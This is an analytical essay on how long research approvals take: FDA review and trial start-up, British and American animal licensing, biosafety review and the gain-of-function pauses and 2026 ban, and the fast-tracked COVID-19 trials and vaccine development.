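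FDA accepts some of the blame for the length of this stage. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, Karim Mikhail, who heads the FDA center that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, says the agency's guidance wasn't written specifically for first trials in people. He also says sponsors submit unneeded data because they fear a clinical hold. Sponsors usually get one meeting to settle questions about animal studies, manufacturing and the trial itself, and FDA's advice at that meeting isn't binding.

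The 30-day review can therefore delay a trial by far more than 30 days. A company that expects FDA to stop its trial over a missing animal study may spend months on one that the agency would not have asked for. But regulation doesn't cause all of the 380 days, because a responsible company would manufacture the drug carefully and test it in animals even if nobody required it to.

Some IRBs will not review a protocol until the IND takes effect. HHS criticizes this practice, which lengthens the wait by running two reviews consecutively when they could overlap.

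### Where "up to 13 months" comes from

HHS cites *Assessing Study Start-up Practices, Performance, and Perceptions* (2018) for the delay of up to 13 months after FDA's review. The article is based on the same survey that Harper and colleagues reported, and its abstract gives the average as five to six months.

Harper and colleagues give averages of 25.7 weeks for sites a company had worked with before and 35.6 weeks for new ones. Mary Jo Lamberti, who led the analysis, described the average as eight months, according to BioSpace's *Accelerating the Start of Clinical Trials*. Even companies that were completely unsatisfied with their own process averaged 42.6 weeks at new sites, or about ten months.

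A wait of 13 months is still plausible for a slow trial, because it is only slightly more than one standard deviation (about 18.5 weeks) above the average answer for new sites. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial of a monitoring device for children that averaged 14 months from contacting a hospital to enrolling the first patient there.

The larger problem is that the survey covers a different period from the one HHS describes. It measures from when a company begins looking for hospitals, which can be long before FDA has replied, to when the site is ready to enroll, so it leaves out the wait for the first patient. CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD* (2018) reports that start-up activities such as contract and budget negotiations took about 61% of the total time. Start-up averaged 17.5 weeks at familiar sites and 22 weeks at new ones, or about four to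 five months.

HHS's source therefore supports a typical start-up time of four to five months, some of which can overlap with FDA's review. It doesn't show that 13 months is either a usual delay after that review or a maximum.

### Which of these waits the law fixes

The table uses HHS's figures for the FDA stages and Vanderbilt's medians for the three hospital reviews. The last two rows come from AACI and Friends of Cancer Research.

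| Stage | Reported time | Kind of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the pre-IND meeting | Up to 60 days | Queue |
| Meeting request to IND filing | 380 days on average, including the wait for the meeting | Preparation work, queue, and observation time in animal and stability tests |
| FDA review of the IND | 30 days | Statutory clock |
| Scientific review | 70 days | Queue and preparation work |
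| IRB review | 47 days | Queue and preparation work |
| Contracts and grants | 78.5 days | Mostly preparation work, including negotiation |
| Last major step to opening | 50 days | Preparation work and queue |
| Finding the first patient | 93 days | None of the four; an eligible patient has to appear and agree |

Of the times in the table, only FDA's 30-day review period is set by law. It is also the shortest, though some IRBs now finish sooner than that. If a drug spent 380 days on the way to its IND, 30 days with FDA and 171 days waiting for a hospital to open the trial, FDA's review would take up about 5% of the total. Abolishing the review period would save a month at most, and would remove FDA's chance to stop an unsafe trial before anyone takes the drug.

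It is unclear how much time faster drafting and analysis could save on the other waits, because none of these studies measured the hours people spent working on a protocol separately from the days when no one was working on it. The contract is the clearest example of a delay that no regulator imposes. The sponsor and the hospital could sign on the first day if they agreed on the terms, and HHS recommends master agreements, which settle the standard terms once for a series of trials.

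Sponsors also create work by changing their plans. An amendment during contract negotiations can reopen questions about money. The finding that 45% of amendments were at least somewhat avoidable doesn't show that better planning would remove 45% of the delay, because it measures the number of amendments rather than the days lost to them. Some amendments are necessary, such as those made when early patients react badly to a dose.

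HHS calls the burden of avoidable amendments "self-inflicted". Uncertainty about FDA's response to an amendment can cause delay even when the rules let the sponsor proceed without waiting for it. FDA plans to build an online tracker to show sponsors when its reviewers have looked at a change and decided to take no action.

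## Licences for animal experiments in Britain and the United States

In the US, the gene therapy team could begin its mouse study once committees at its university had approved it. In Britain it would also need the national government's permission. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires separate licences for each person who carries out procedures on animals, for the project and for the place where the work happens. The Act also sets a deadline for the government to decide on a project. American law leaves the decision to the institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) and sets no national deadline.

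### A British project licence

The university usually already holds a licence for its animal facility, and researchers can get personal licences after training. The project licence is the hardest to get. It covers a programme of work lasting up to five years and limits how much suffering each procedure may cause. The team first submits its application to the university's Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, a local committee advised by a vet and animal care staff. The application then goes to the Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU), part of the Home Office, where an inspector weighs the harm to the animals against the likely benefits.

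The government has 40 working days, or eight weeks, to decide. It may extend this once, by up to 15 working days, if the project is complex or draws on several disciplines. The Act still requires a licence if the government misses the deadline, so the work can't begin by default, as it can under FDA's 30-day clock.

The inspector can also send the application back for changes, and ASRU then allows itself another 40 working days, or 55 for a complex project, to review the new version. According to Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2025), a minister said that applications over the previous four years had gone through an average of 2.55 versions before approval. If every version took the full 40 days, ASRU would spend 102 working days, or about 20 weeks, on an average application, not counting the time applicants spent on revisions.

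That is a calculation from targets. ASRU's account of its licensing work in 2024 doesn't include decision times, and in December 2025 ASRU was still planning dashboards to show its performance, according to the Animals in Science Committee's *Minutes of the 49th Meeting* (2025). Older averages in Hansard, Parliament's official record, are shorter, at just under 40 working days in early 2000 (*Animal Experiments*) and 26 in the year to March 2004 (Hansard, 2004).

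Some of the wait is time spent queuing for an inspector. At the end of 2024 ASRU had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time licensing inspectors. It granted 472 new project licences that year and made 905 amendments to existing ones, or about 168 decisions per inspector. Applications that raise special concerns, such as severe procedures on dogs or monkeys, may also go to the national Animals in Science Committee for advice. Referring these applications one by one lengthens licensing. In *Thematic PLA review process letter from ASC Chair to Lord Hanson* (2025), the committee's chair, Robinson, proposed reviewing similar licences together instead.

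Preparing the application also takes a large share of the time. The University of Edinburgh tells researchers that applying for a project licence can take up to a year. NC3Rs, the national centre that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, reviewed the process for the Home Office in *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026). It found that some licences run to several hundred pages. Applicants must enter much of the same information more than once. NC3Rs estimates that a new form would be about a quarter shorter, and people it consulted thought that up to 80% of the procedural steps in licences were common enough to standardize. It therefore proposes a national library of steps that ASRU has already approved.

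Software could probably fill in a repetitive form quickly, but the Home Office could also stop asking the same question twice.

### The American committee

An American team sends its protocol to the office of its Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC), where staff check it before the members see it. Any member may ask for the full committee to discuss it. If nobody does, one or more designated members can approve it without a meeting. According to the University of Illinois' *Timetable for Protocol Approval*, about 85% of protocols don't need the full committee. The rest wait for a monthly meeting.

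With no national deadline, review times vary by institution. Washington University in St. Louis publishes its times in *IACUC Metrics*, and Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* gives quarterly figures for Indianapolis. UCSF's *FAQs* and Western Washington University's *Review Timelines* give researchers estimates for planning.

| Institution | New protocol | Substantial change |
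|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois | 28 days | 26 days |
| WashU, fiscal 2026 | 49 days | 29 days |
| Indiana University, Indianapolis, fiscal 2025 | 47–55 days (quarterly medians) | 15–18 days (quarterly medians) |
| Western Washington University | 9–11 weeks | 9–11 weeks for a new species or site |
| UCSF | 10–12 weeks | 2–8 weeks |

In the Indianapolis figures, the median protocol reached review in five to seven days, so most of the roughly seven weeks came afterward, presumably while reviewers asked questions and investigators revised their answers. A team that replied the same day could shorten that part without any change in the rules. Florida State University's *ACUC Review Time Data* similarly warns that the total time to approval may depend on how fast the investigator responds.

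These times look shorter than the British ones, especially since the British regulator's eight weeks begin only after a local committee has finished its own review. But the comparison is rough, because Edinburgh's "up to a year" covers the whole application process, whereas the American figures start at submission. One British licence can also cover several protocols for five years, while American protocols generally need a fresh review every three years. UCSF estimates 10 to 12 weeks for renewing a protocol, the same as for a new one.

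### When one experiment changes the next

Suppose the first mice show that the gene therapy works only at a higher dose, and that this dose inflames the liver. The team wants to add an anti-inflammatory drug and take blood samples more often. Whether it has to wait depends on what its approval already covers.

In the US, the size of a change determines who reviews it. Office staff can approve a new team member, usually within days. If the committee already has a policy on, say, anesthetics or dosing, a vet can confirm that a change fits it, which takes 5.5 days at WashU. A change that would cause more pain or bring in another species has to go to designated members or the full committee, which takes 29 days at WashU.

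In Britain, a change to an experiment needs an amendment only if it falls outside the licence's limits. ASRU aims to decide on amendments within 40 working days. NC3Rs found that licences often contain so much technical detail that a minor change of method may require an amendment even if it wouldn't make the animals suffer more.

These waits add up for a team that learns from each experiment before designing the next. A series of four three-week experiments takes 12 weeks with no new approvals. If each of the three redesigns needs committee approval, at WashU's 29 days each, the series takes about 24 weeks. If each needs only the vet's approval, it takes a little over 14. A British team that needed three amendments, each taking the full 40 working days, would finish after 36 weeks. These totals include no time for thinking, so a team that analyzed its results instantly would still wait as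 long.

Teams try to avoid this by asking for more than they expect to need. NC3Rs says that British applicants sometimes try to cover every eventuality, including unlikely side effects, to avoid amendments and breaches. This probably helps to explain why amendments are so much rarer in Britain. ASRU made 905 amendments in 2024, and 2,315 project licences were active at the end of that year, or about 0.4 amendments per licence. In fiscal 2022 WashU approved 1,977 amendments and had 699 approved protocols, or about 2.8 per protocol. Much of the gap, though, comes from different definitions of an amendment. American amendments include changes of staff and funding, and Medical College of Wisconsin's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Processing Stats Report 2021* counts 365 requests to change staff and 262 to change funding. Britain covers staff through their personal licences.

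A broad licence saves time but reduces scrutiny. British protocols label each step mandatory or optional, but reviewers can't tell which optional steps a team will combine in the same animal, so they can't easily judge how much it will suffer in total. NC3Rs proposes that applicants describe a typical case and a worst case instead. The licence would set the limits on suffering and leave the team freer to choose its methods, and the institution would review the details of each experiment in a study plan. Some people NC3Rs consulted feared that less detail would make the procedures harder to scrutinize. The proposal seems a good trade if institutions read the study plans, because those plans describe the experiment the animal will actually undergo.

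### Hours of paperwork

Approvals also take up researchers' working hours, and these hours can differ greatly from the delay to the study. A form that takes an afternoon to complete can hold up a study for two months. If a team does a month of paperwork while waiting for a grant, that work may not delay the study at all.

In 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*. It sets out 53 options for Congress, agencies and institutions, some of which concern research with animals, people and hazardous biological agents. It describes overlapping and inconsistent requirements in all three areas. In animal research, for example, the Department of Agriculture enforces a law that excludes laboratory-bred mice and rats, while NIH's policy covers all vertebrates in research that NIH supports.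 The options generally aim to harmonize requirements, match them to the risk of the work and use technology to make compliance easier.

The report draws on a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of research institutions and federal agencies. About 11,000 researchers who led federally funded projects estimated how they divided their research time. On average, they estimated that 44% went on meeting requirements rather than on research itself. This "administrative time" includes writing grant proposals, managing budgets and staff and preparing progress reports, as well as getting approvals, so the 44% is a poor measure of the time taken up by IACUCs. The figure also comes from the estimates of people who chose to reply, and those most annoyed by paperwork may have been the most likely to do so.

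### Whether review protects the animals

Animals can't refuse to take part in experiments, and a scientist who wants the result is poorly placed to judge alone whether it justifies the pain, so someone else has to review the plan. British researchers carried out 2.54 million procedures in 2025, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain, 2025* (2026).

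Refusals are a poor measure of whether reviewers make a difference. The government told the UK Parliament that it had refused one project licence application between January 2021 and January 2025, and explained that the regulator returns applications for changes instead. The average of 2.55 versions shows that the documents change, but not how often the experiments do. At a meeting recorded in the University of Cambridge's *AWERB Standing Committee minutes* (2025), the local committee asked one applicant to explain how they had arrived at the number of animals and why they needed so many. Such questions might lead a scientist to use fewer animals, or only to justify the same number more clearly.

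In the best-known American test of protocol review, *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), Scott Plous and Harold Herzog had second committees review 150 protocols that 50 IACUCs had already considered. The two committees' judgments agreed no more often than chance would predict, even on painful experiments, so at least some of the decisions depended on which committee reviewed the protocol. Either committee might still have improved the protocols it reviewed, and the study is now 25 years old.

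Licences also give a regulator terms to enforce. ASRU confirmed 146 breaches in 2024, including 68 that involved failing to keep to a project licence. The 146 breaches caused more than brief, mild pain or distress to 189 animals, down from 553 the year before. Institutions reported more than two-thirds of the cases themselves. These figures cover harm that happened despite the rules, and as with IRBs, nobody has a comparable count of the harm that review prevented.

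### When the drug regulator wants animal data

An IACUC or the Home Office decides whether a team may use animals, but FDA decides whether a drug can be given to people without results from an animal study. If FDA stops asking for a study, the company avoids both the committee's review and the months spent observing the animals.

Congress removed the explicit reference to animal tests from the drug law in December 2022, but a company still has to convince FDA that a first dose is safe enough to try in people. HHS lists three draft guidances since then that describe where FDA would accept fewer animal studies. The December 2025 draft would reduce testing on monkeys and other primates for monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses to recognize its targets. HHS says that developing one such drug may use hundreds of animals. The March 2026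 draft deals more generally with "new approach methodologies", a term that includes cell-based tests and computer models. The May 2026 draft covers biological cancer drugs and "conjugated" products, such as an antibody with a toxic drug attached.

FDA decides how much animal data to ask for based on the risk to the people in the trial and what it already knows about the drug. It may ask for less when the volunteers have a life-threatening disease than when they are healthy, and less for a familiar type of drug than for one with a new target. HHS says another animal study would add little when, for example, human data already answer the question, animal results are known to be uninformative for that class of product, or the class's toxic effects are highly predictable. The savings will therefore be mainly on drugs that resemble earlier ones. FDA also plans to let companies reuse data from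 one product to support the next, so the gene therapy team might benefit if it used a well-studied virus as its carrier.

To replace an animal study with a model, a company has to define what FDA calls the "context of use", meaning the question the model will be used to answer. It then has to show that the model's results are reliable and relevant to what would happen in a person. Tests on cultured liver cells might predict direct damage to the liver but miss an immune reaction that starts elsewhere in the body. FDA considers the model's results along with everything else known about the drug, so a model may replace one animal study but not all of them. The three guidances are still drafts, and FDA plans to revise them in response to public comments.

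Animal tests can continue for years after an alternative has been validated. The Animals in Science Committee's *Minutes of the 50th Meeting* (2026) record a member asking why Britain had set the end of 2026 as its date for phasing out skin irritation tests on live animals, when an international body had validated an alternative 16 years earlier. A government official guessed that the alternative had already replaced most of the tests and that only unusual cases remained. Another member pointed out that international guidelines may still oblige a regulator to require an animal test when a validated alternative exists.

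## Pauses and reviews of research on dangerous pathogens

Ethics boards and animal committees protect the people and animals in an experiment. Biosafety review also protects people outside it, such as a technician's family or the laboratory's neighbors. It adds a few weeks to most projects, but the wait has been much longer for some experiments on dangerous pathogens. Since 2012, researchers or the US government have halted such work three times, each time for more than a year.

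### Routine biosafety approval

Under NIH's guidelines, an institutional biosafety committee must approve genetic changes to a disease-causing microbe before the work begins. Low-risk work with harmless microbes can begin once researchers notify the committee, which reviews it afterward. A few experiments, such as those with genes for the most potent toxins, also need NIH's own approval.

Indiana University publishes review times for its Bloomington campus. In the year to June 2022, new studies that went to the full committee took a median of 53 to 59 days to approve, depending on the quarter. The median time to the first review was 23 to 34 days, so much of the wait probably came later, while investigators answered questions. Minor amendments took a day or two. Deciding that a study was exempt from approval took about 38 to 41 days.

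For 2023–24, Indiana University reports a median of 57 days for review by the full committee and 26 days for review by its biosafety officer. The difference roughly indicates how much time NIH's proposed delegated review might save, but the officer presumably handled the simpler studies.

Part of the wait for approval is for a committee to meet. The committee at Iowa State University meets once a month and wants protocols seven business days in advance. A researcher who misses that deadline by a day waits five or six weeks for the next meeting, although the university says approval takes no more than four weeks on average. UNC Charlotte's *IBC Review Processes* tells researchers to allow three to six weeks for work with microbes that can cause disease. Advarra, which reviews gene therapy trials for more than 1,500 sites, advertises ten days or less from submission to review in its *IBC services*.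 That is a sales claim, and it doesn't cover the time to approval. If it is roughly right, though, a university could probably shorten its wait by holding more meetings.

### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

Gain-of-function research here means experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Scientists do these experiments to anticipate how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service.

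| Pause | Length | Who ordered it | What happened to the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | 12 months | The researchers themselves | Work resumed, later in the US than elsewhere |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | 38 months | The White House | NIH let 10 of 21 continue before the pause ended |
| From May 2025 | 17 months by October 2026 | The president | About 40 still suspended |

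The first pause began after two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. The discussion took a year, and scientists with American funding then had to wait another month for HHS to publish rules on which of these studies it would support.

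Accidents at federal laboratories led to the second pause. In the summer of 2014, CDC discovered it might have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Both accidents made it harder to argue that the best laboratories don't make mistakes, though neither involved gain-of-function research. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists to suspend work already under way. An advisory board then spent much of the next two years weighing the risks and benefits.

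NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a layer of review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous, as reported in The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). An HHS panel carried out that review and handled only three projects in its first five years. Few scientists may have been proposing such experiments, but the panel also saw only what the funding agency chose to send it, and an agency that wants to fund a study isn't the best judge of whether the study needs outside review.

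In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy. It covered research that might make pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic, and "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could use to do harm. Institutions had a year to prepare, but many of the staff who would have to apply the policy found its wording ambiguous. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 but never did. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to replace it.

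### The order of May 2025

The order required officials to deliver a new policy within 120 days, and until then "dangerous gain-of-function research" had to pause, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

In a notice of 18 June, NIH (2025) said it would accept no requests for exceptions to the pause. It also gave everyone with an NIH award 12 days to check their research for affected work that the agency had missed.

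Staff at NIH's institute for infectious diseases drew up the list of projects to pause. They first identified every project that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate. NIH seems to have paused some projects that its own specialists thought were outside the definition.

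Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. In a letter, Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that some of the paused projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. In September 2026, 40 projects were still on hold.

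### The ban of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) goes further than any earlier rule because it bans federal funding for "dangerous" experiments instead of adding another review. An experiment is dangerous if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. The ban includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

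Experiments that only *might* produce one of these outcomes can still get funding, but they have to pass through several hands:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposal could fall under the definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it could, the scientist and a new committee at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying for the grant.
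3. If the agency wants to fund the work, they write a full assessment and a plan for preventing any banned result.
4. A single new federal review body makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days of receiving the documents.
5. The agency decides.

Most laboratories would also need approval from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The federal body can finish an expedited review within 30 days, but only for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

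The suspended projects can't enter this process yet, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps them paused until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The review body is due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows agencies until January. If agencies meet the November date, the paperwork for a suspended project is ready that day, and the review takes the full 90 days, the project could restart in mid-February 2027, after a pause of 21 months, or more than a third of a five-year grant.

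These rules apply only to institutions that take federal money for life sciences research. Those institutions must also look for risky work paid for by other funders and report it each year. The policy says that stopping such research nationwide would require a new law. Reason (2025) pointed out that Congress would also have to act to place oversight outside the department that funds the research. The new review body is called independent, but the funding agencies are setting it up.

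### Waiting without a deadline

A researcher waiting for an IRB is usually waiting for a meeting or a reply, but the researchers whose projects NIH suspended in 2025 were waiting for the government to decide what the rules would be. They could not speed up that decision, even with better applications, and more reviewers would not have helped.

The suspensions continued after officials missed the 120-day deadline for the new pathogen policy, whereas a drug trial can start by default once FDA's 30-day review period ends. The 90-day limit on the new federal review is also only a target, and the policy has no provision for a project to start if the reviewers miss it.

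These decisions are also more political than the ones an IRB makes. The Obama administration imposed a pause, the first Trump administration ended it, the Biden administration wrote broader rules, and the second Trump administration scrapped them a day before they were due to take effect. Some of these changes reflect experience, especially of COVID-19. But a government can't determine by experiment how much risk to the public it should accept in return for knowledge that might help in a later outbreak.

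Delay is also partly the purpose of these pauses and reviews. An IRB that takes 70 days to approve a harmless study has wasted most of them, but a government that bans an experiment because it could start an epidemic wants the experiment never to happen. Counting the lost days as a harm in that case assumes that the experiment should have gone ahead, which is the question in dispute. Delaying research that turns out to be harmless is still a real loss, and most of the argument is about how many such projects the rules cover.

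### Risk to people who never agreed

People who live near a laboratory can't refuse its risks the way a volunteer can refuse to join a drug trial, and an infection that escapes may reach people on another continent. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people. It killed one of them, the mother of a student who worked there.

The worst accidents would be so much larger that even a tiny probability matters. If an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that killed ten million people, its expected toll would be ten deaths. No ethics board would approve a study expected to kill ten volunteers. The weak point of this argument is the probability, which nobody has measured, and published estimates of laboratory risks differ enormously. The origin of COVID-19 might have supplied some evidence, but scientists still disagree about it.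 Some suspect a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

Misuse is a separate danger from laboratory accidents, because a published result can help someone cause an outbreak deliberately. The policy therefore treats information as a possible source of harm.

NIH's director says in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that dangerous gain-of-function research can significantly endanger American lives. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the policy's breadth. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he argues that no list can cover every risky experiment scientists may devise, so gray areas need case-by-case review. Earlier rules relied on lists, and a scientist could stay outside them by working on an unlisted pathogen.

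### What researchers say they lose

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says it supports strong oversight, but in its statement on the policy (ASM, 2026) it objects that the banned categories are so broad that stopping all such work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Infectious disease experts make a similar case in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Health officials who know in advance that a particular change makes a virus spread more easily, for instance, can watch for it in samples from farms and hospitals. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of taking the risk of banning the research.

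The policy says that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products. That gives more protection to a company making a vaccine than to the basic research the vaccine may depend on. The policy is also unclear about how to treat benefits. A footnote says reviewers should weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm to society, but the main text bans any study that meets the definition. The value of the lost knowledge is a guess, as is the probability of an accident. Nobody has a reliable count of the lives that gain-of-function research has saved.

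Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, says its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Research counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and careful scientists could easily disagree about whether a 1% chance is trivial.

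The penalties encourage scientists to be cautious. A researcher who fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is not risky. Someone who wrongly flags a harmless project faces only months of review. Many will therefore flag doubtful projects, and others will choose a different subject. 虎嗅网 quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

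The critics' argument is strongest for tuberculosis. The case for stopping research rests on the chance of a pandemic, and it is strong for the few experiments that could plausibly start one. It hardly applies to a slow, treatable infection that is already widespread. NIH could answer that it meant to pause everything briefly and identify the harmless projects later, which would have been reasonable if the new policy had arrived in four months as planned. But the earlier pause shows that NIH could have started identifying them sooner, since it let ten projects continue before that pause ended.

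### New checks because of AI

AI has given governments a reason to add approvals. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The White House's 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences sets up a group of federal agencies to monitor work that combines AI with biology.

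The policy allows computer work, such as using software to design a new form of a biological agent, unless the project involves a country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to create the agent in a laboratory. Better AI would therefore bring a project to review sooner but wouldn't shorten the review. If AI also led scientists to propose more such experiments, a queue could form at the single federal review body.

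Governments have also proposed checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The gene therapy team would probably buy its gene from a company that makes DNA to order. Many of these companies already compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and confirm the customer's identity. If there is a match, an employee reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a federal framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders. President Trump's order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. The AI Action Plan then proposed making screening a condition of federal research funding and enforcing it, instead of accepting a company's word that it screens.

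For most orders this should add very little time, because software can compare the sequences automatically. But scientists with a legitimate reason to order DNA from a dangerous pathogen, including those who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests, would have to wait for a person to read their explanation.

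## Trials and vaccines during COVID-19, when approval was fast

The US government paused pathogen research because it doubted that some of the experiments should happen at all. In early 2020, by contrast, governments wanted trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines to begin at once. British and American regulators kept most of the usual approvals but granted them in days. The time these projects still took roughly shows how long such research needs when approval causes little delay.

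### RECOVERY, from protocol to first patient

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, six days after the team submitted the protocol for ethical and regulatory approval (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*). Those six days covered both review and the last preparations at the first hospital. The trial is famous for taking nine days from protocol to first patient, and The BMJ's *Covid-19* dates the draft to 10 March. But Peter Horby, who led the trial with Martin Landray, says in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* (2024) that Landray had a first draft by 6 March, which makes it 13 days.

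Some of the work began before the protocol was written. British funders had invited proposals on 4 February, and Horby had applied to run a similar trial in China. By the time they agreed to fund it, on 5 March, the Chinese epidemic was under control, so they asked him to consider moving the trial to Britain or the EU. The trial enrolled its first patient 44 days after the funders' invitation. That is still very fast, since a year or 18 months would be normal, as Richard Haynes, who worked on RECOVERY, told The Biomedical Scientist in *which drugs work*.

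REMAP-CAP, an international trial of pneumonia treatments in intensive care, enrolled its first COVID-19 patient ten days before RECOVERY did. Its researchers already had funding, approvals, data systems and staff, and they began adapting the protocol on 31 January, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

RECOVERY's team had to get its approvals from scratch, but a single ethics approval and a single regulatory approval covered the whole country. The National Health Service (NHS) also had standard research contracts and costs, so the team avoided the long contract negotiations common at American hospitals. Britain's chief medical officers told hospitals that the trial was a national priority. Oxford Population Health, the university department that coordinated the trial, reported that RECOVERY didn't have to wait in the queue at ethics committees, regulators or individual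 hospitals. Ed Juszczak, one of the team, said the reviews were still appropriately robust.

The team also left out much of the work that hospitals do in a conventional trial. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) lists the differences. Patients got a three-page information leaflet, and hospital staff trained themselves in 20 minutes. Staff filled in a one-page form when a patient joined and another after 28 days, or earlier if the patient went home or died. National health records supplied most of the rest. No committee re-examined each outcome, and there was no placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. That would be a serious weakness in a trial measuring pain, but it matters much less when the main outcome is death.

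RECOVERY's first drugs were already in use for other diseases, so researchers didn't have to spend months establishing a safe first dose. The trial's design drew heavily on ISIS-2, a heart attack trial from the 1980s. Rory Collins, one of the leaders of ISIS-2, was among the first people Horby asked for advice.

Each patient's main outcome was known within 28 days, so how soon the trial produced a result depended mostly on how fast it recruited. With about a quarter of patients dying, the investigators calculated that they needed 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths, or about 100 fewer deaths per 2,000 patients. At the April peak, more than 400 patients joined every day. The team stopped recruiting to the dexamethasone group on 8 June and announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient enrolled. Dexamethasone, a cheap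 steroid, had cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among others receiving oxygen.

NHS England estimated that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021, or about 2,400 for each month after the announcement. If RECOVERY had taken a year to open, many thousands more people might therefore have died, though other steroid trials would probably have supplied some of the missing evidence.

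Quick approval didn't always get a drug to patients quickly. Horby and Landray had been asking to test molnupiravir, an antiviral pill, since October 2021. On 13 December an expert panel recommended that RECOVERY test it, and the team had ethical and regulatory approval within a week. The government then refused to supply the drug, and only agreed to on 18 January. The team eventually recruited 923 patients for the comparison, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Horby suspects that complacency or fatigue had set in.

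### An mRNA vaccine in eleven months

A new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve, according to Heather Hallett's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, which presents the public inquiry's findings on vaccines and drugs. The company Moderna and NIH completed this process for their COVID-19 vaccine 342 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Their vaccine uses tiny particles of fat to carry messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule with instructions for making a protein. The recipient's cells use these instructions to make the virus's "spike" protein, which the immune system learns to recognize.

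| Dates in 2020 | Days | Event at the end of the interval | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January | 2 | Moderna and NIH settle the vaccine's sequence | Design |
| 13 January–7 February | 25 | Moderna finishes the first batch for use in people | Manufacture |
| 7–24 February | 17 | Moderna ships the batch to NIH | Quality tests on the batch |
| 24 February–4 March | 9 | FDA allows the first trial | Approval |
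| 4–16 March | 12 | First volunteer receives a dose | Recruitment and preparation |
| 16 March–27 July | 133 | Phase 3, the large trial of whether the vaccine works, begins | Testing doses and safety; preparing phase 3 |
| 27 July–16 November | 112 | First efficacy result | Recruitment, the gap between doses, waiting for infections |
| 16–30 November | 14 | Moderna applies for emergency authorization | More infections and safety follow-up |
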